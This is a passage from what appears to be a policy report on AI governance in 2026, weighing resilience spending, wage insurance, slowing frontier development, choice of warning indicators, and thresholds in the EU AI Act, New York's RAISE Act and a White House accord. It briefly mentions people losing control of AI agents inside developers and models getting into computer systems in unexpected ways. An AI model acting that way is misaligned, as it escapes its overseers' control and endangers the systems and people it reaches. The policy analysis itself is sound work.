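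Spending on resilience is unlikely to be wasted, because better-defended hospitals are useful whether or not the benchmark scores are right. Resilience can also help against threats nobody planned for. AI companies recently made discoveries that affect the security of current encryption. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the White House repeated its assessment that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, the White House also said that the government has for decades encouraged better security practices, including a move to systems that can withstand quantum computers. If the assessment is right, preparing for quantum computers gives the country a start on dealing with the AI discoveries.

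The approach has two weaknesses. Repairs are slow, which is the problem buying time is supposed to solve, so the two policies work better together than as alternatives. Well-defended hospitals and power companies also may not be enough if people lose control of AI agents inside the company that built them.

Tawil applies the same idea to jobs and proposes two measures he thinks all sides could accept: better data, and pilots of wage insurance and short training programmes. Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the wages they lose when they take a lower-paid job, and research suggests that it raised the long-term earnings of workers who lost jobs to trade. Training is riskier. The benefits of an important earlier American programme seem to have faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete, and AI makes it harder to guess which skills will last. Small pilots cost little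 if disruption never comes, and governments can expand them if it does.

### Slowing the frontier

The "pacing" proposals of 2026 would change the speed of AI development. Amodei wants developers to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and Lifland thinks this could take many years. Proposals in Congress range from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, and one newly elected member, William Lawrence of Michigan, has called for a pause, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The White House prefers cooperation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

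If scores overstate what AI can do, the case for a slowdown is weaker, because the danger is further away than it looks and firms may be waiting for the improvements that a slowdown would delay. If adoption is slow, customers lose less from a slowdown at first, because they still have AI abilities they haven't used. A slowdown would also reduce the overhang. In the earlier example of slow adoption, the unused share of work would shrink from 35 points to about 23 over four years if AI stopped improving, instead of growing to about 40.

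A slowdown would harm the AI companies more than their customers, and it would harm the country more if rivals didn't join. These harms don't depend much on why the gap exists. When the cause is uncertain, a short pause with a stated purpose, such as finishing a security system, is easier to justify than an open-ended one because the government can check whether the work is done.

### Which indicator suits which policy

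Economic statistics are a sensible guide to labour policy because they measure the problems it is meant to fix. They lag behind AI capability, but that matters less for wage insurance, which pays out after a job loss. Training has to start sooner, and for that Tawil suggests watching firms that adopt AI early, including how much they spend on it and how many junior staff they hire. He also wants the Labor Department to work with AI developers and payroll companies on more detailed data than the Census Bureau collects.

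The same statistics would be a poor guide to misuse. A criminal group can use AI to attack a hospital even when only a fifth of firms use AI, and nobody would see the attack coming from employment or productivity data.

| Policy | Indicator that suits it | When it gives warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Wages and employment by occupation | After the job losses begin |
| Training programmes | AI spending and junior hiring at early adopters | Before most firms follow |
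| Safeguards against cyberattacks | Tests on realistic networks; the lag of open-weight models | Before attacks, if testers get the best out of the models |
| Safeguards against biological weapons | Trials with people in laboratories | Before attacks, but often after newer models have appeared |
| Oversight or slowing of AI research | The pace of progress inside AI companies | Soon after the acceleration begins |

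### What current laws measure

Most existing laws use none of these indicators to decide whom they cover.

| Rule | What brings a developer or system under it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest duties for general-purpose models | Chiefly training that used more than 10^25 operations | Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, "high-risk" systems | The use, such as hiring | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
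| New York's RAISE Act | Training above 10^26 operations; for the fullest duties, also revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer, in a law modelled on New York's and California's | 1 January 2027; outside audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Having signed it | First deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

Inflated test scores can't distort a measure of the computing power used to train a model. But this measures what went into the model, not what it can do, and developers can now improve a finished model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take about 7 × 10^25 next year and fall outside the New York law despite having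 the same abilities.

The revenue test has a different fault. It counts the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, according to the New York State Senate's text of the definitions. A small company could therefore build a dangerous model and escape the most extensive duties because it had few customers so far, which is more likely when adoption is slow.

The EU's high-risk duties also depend on how a system is used, which suits harms such as unfair hiring, but they don't cover a model that a developer runs only internally. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Its powers over general-purpose models began that August. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on Bengio and colleagues' report, describes it as uncertain whether those powers can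 close the gap between capabilities and safeguards.

New York's reporting duties suit the problem better than its thresholds do. Developers must disclose serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*. Those reports could reveal a danger before it reaches any customers. On 17 November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, and large developers have to register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add outside audits to check what companies report, but they don't start until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort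 to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The White House accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. The six companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, they promised to set minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. The controls are meant to cover cyber and biological security, and to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. None of these steps depends on a benchmark score or an economic statistic, so they could start quickly whichever explanation of the gap is right, if the companies keep their word.

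Congress may add a more direct indicator. After Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Lori Trahan began reworking the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. If passed, it would be the first of these laws to specifically address the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Trahan's Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes, and divided government makes the timing of any law uncertain.

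Federal law could also make the states slower to respond. At a debate on 1 December, the Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year limit on state AI laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Over three years, time horizons would grow about 35-fold if they doubled every seven months, and 512-fold if they doubled every four.
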